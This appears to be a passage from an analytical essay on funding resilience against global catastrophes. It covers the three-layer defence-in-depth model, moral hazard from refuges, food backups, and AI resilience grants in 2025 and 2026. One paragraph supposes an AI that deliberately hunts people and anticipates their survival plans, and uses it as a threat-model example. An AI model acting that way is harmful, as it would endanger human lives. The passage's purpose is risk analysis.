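### Three layers of defence

Low spending can itself make a fallback a good buy. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide protection into three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from killing everyone. If the chances of a danger getting past each layer are *c*, *g* and *e*, the chance of extinction is

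*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Halving the chance that a danger gets past any one of the three layers also halves *p*, so the best layer to improve is the one where people can do this most cheaply. Suppose every tenfold increase in spending on a layer halves that chance. If people have already spent $1 billion on prevention and $1 million on resilience, the next halving costs $9 billion for prevention but only $9 million for resilience, a thousandth as much for the same reduction in *p*.

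The argument fails if money cannot improve the neglected layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that a probability close to 100 per cent may be very hard to halve. Their example is a large asteroid strike, which would almost certainly have global effects whatever the response. They would therefore spend the money on deflecting asteroids and securing food.

An AI that deliberately hunts people poses the same problem for resilience, because it could anticipate their plans for survival. Suppose spending $9 million on refuges reduced *e* for such an AI only from 100 to 99.9 per cent. Overall risk would fall by 0.1 per cent, whereas spending the same money on prevention would cut it by almost 0.3 per cent. Resilience has more room to improve against an AI-assisted pandemic or blackout, so the case for funding this neglected layer is much stronger there.

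Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that a large enough budget should cover all three layers, since each becomes harder to improve as spending on it rises. A small budget might be better spent on one layer. Their formula concerns extinction, so it leaves out most of the benefit of keeping people alive through a long power cut. It also ignores interactions between the layers, though preparing a fallback could weaken prevention.

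### Side effects

If leaders believe that society could survive an AI disaster, they may try less hard to prevent one. Economists call this moral hazard. The effect would have to be large to outweigh the benefit of a useful fallback. If a fallback prevents a fifth of the harm from a shock, it does more harm than good only if it makes shocks over 25 per cent more likely, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. For a refuge that prevents just 1 per cent of the harm, the threshold is only about 1 per cent.

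Denkenberger and colleagues estimated the moral hazard of a food backup for nuclear war by looking at how the superpowers responded to the discovery that smoke could block the sun. The discovery raised the expected number of deaths about tenfold. The superpowers then cut their arsenals by about 20 per cent before the Cold War ended, which reduced the potential damage by perhaps 10 per cent. Because this response was so small, they calculated that a food backup would lose only about 1 per cent of its benefit to moral hazard. The two versions of their analysis use 4 per cent and 0.4 per cent for this loss.

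The paper on lost electricity assumes that preparation has zero net effect on the risk of an outage, because two effects might cancel out. Grid operators might spend less on protection, but terrorists who wanted to destroy civilisation might not attempt an attack that people were ready to survive.

Neither estimate applies well to AI companies, which compete for customers and may decide within weeks whether to release a system. Gruetzemacher argues that a backup would also make leaders more willing to shut down a dangerous AI. That would strengthen prevention, but nobody has measured either effect.

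Private shelters make this worry more serious, because the people best able to buy protection may include some of those who decide how fast to develop AI, and a bunker would leave them with less to lose. Vivos charged $50,000 a place in its shelters, and Beckstead reports that it had about four applications for every place it planned. A refuge might preserve humanity whoever is inside, but few private shelters are likely to do so. Public reserves of food and medicine avoid the problem, because decision-makers depend on the same supplies as everyone else.

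The best reply to doubts about the singularity is that some backups are worth having without one. In the 2022 model, the chance of at least one sudden 10 per cent fall in world food production within 20 years is about 17 per cent in Sandberg's version and 46 per cent in the other. Denkenberger and colleagues estimate that preparing for such a fall would cost between $0.20 and $400 per life saved, compared with $900 to $7,000 for global health programmes. Even if the true cost is ten times higher, much of that range is still competitive, without counting any benefit to future generations or any protection against AI shocks. A sealed refuge has no comparable everyday use, so its value depends much more on extreme catastrophes.

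### What funders paid for in 2025 and 2026

Funders have begun to promise large sums for "AI resilience", a term they use broadly. Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* (2026) describes the plans of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to OpenAI. The foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants and expects to invest $25 billion in resilience and medical research combined in the years ahead. The programme covers biological threats, computer security, model safety, and AI's effects on young people. Model safety is prevention in the sense used here. The biological work is closest to a fallback because it includes protective equipment and cleaner indoor air, which could keep essential staff at work during a pandemic.

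OpenAI itself made a separate commitment in September 2026 to give operators of essential services AI tools, training and technical help, first in the United States and later elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). This should make blackouts less likely, but it does not supply water or food during one.

Government grants are much smaller. The AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI resilience* announces 20 British grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for research into protecting infrastructure and social systems that use AI. The institute's Challenge Fund also offers up to £200,000 per project, and its subjects include AI failures or misuse that could disrupt finance, health care and energy.

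None of these programmes includes food reserves, backup power or communications that work without the grid among its aims. The plan for living without electricity would cost 3 to 5 per cent of OpenAI's cyberdefence commitment. Even Sandberg's version supports the first steps, which would cost far less.
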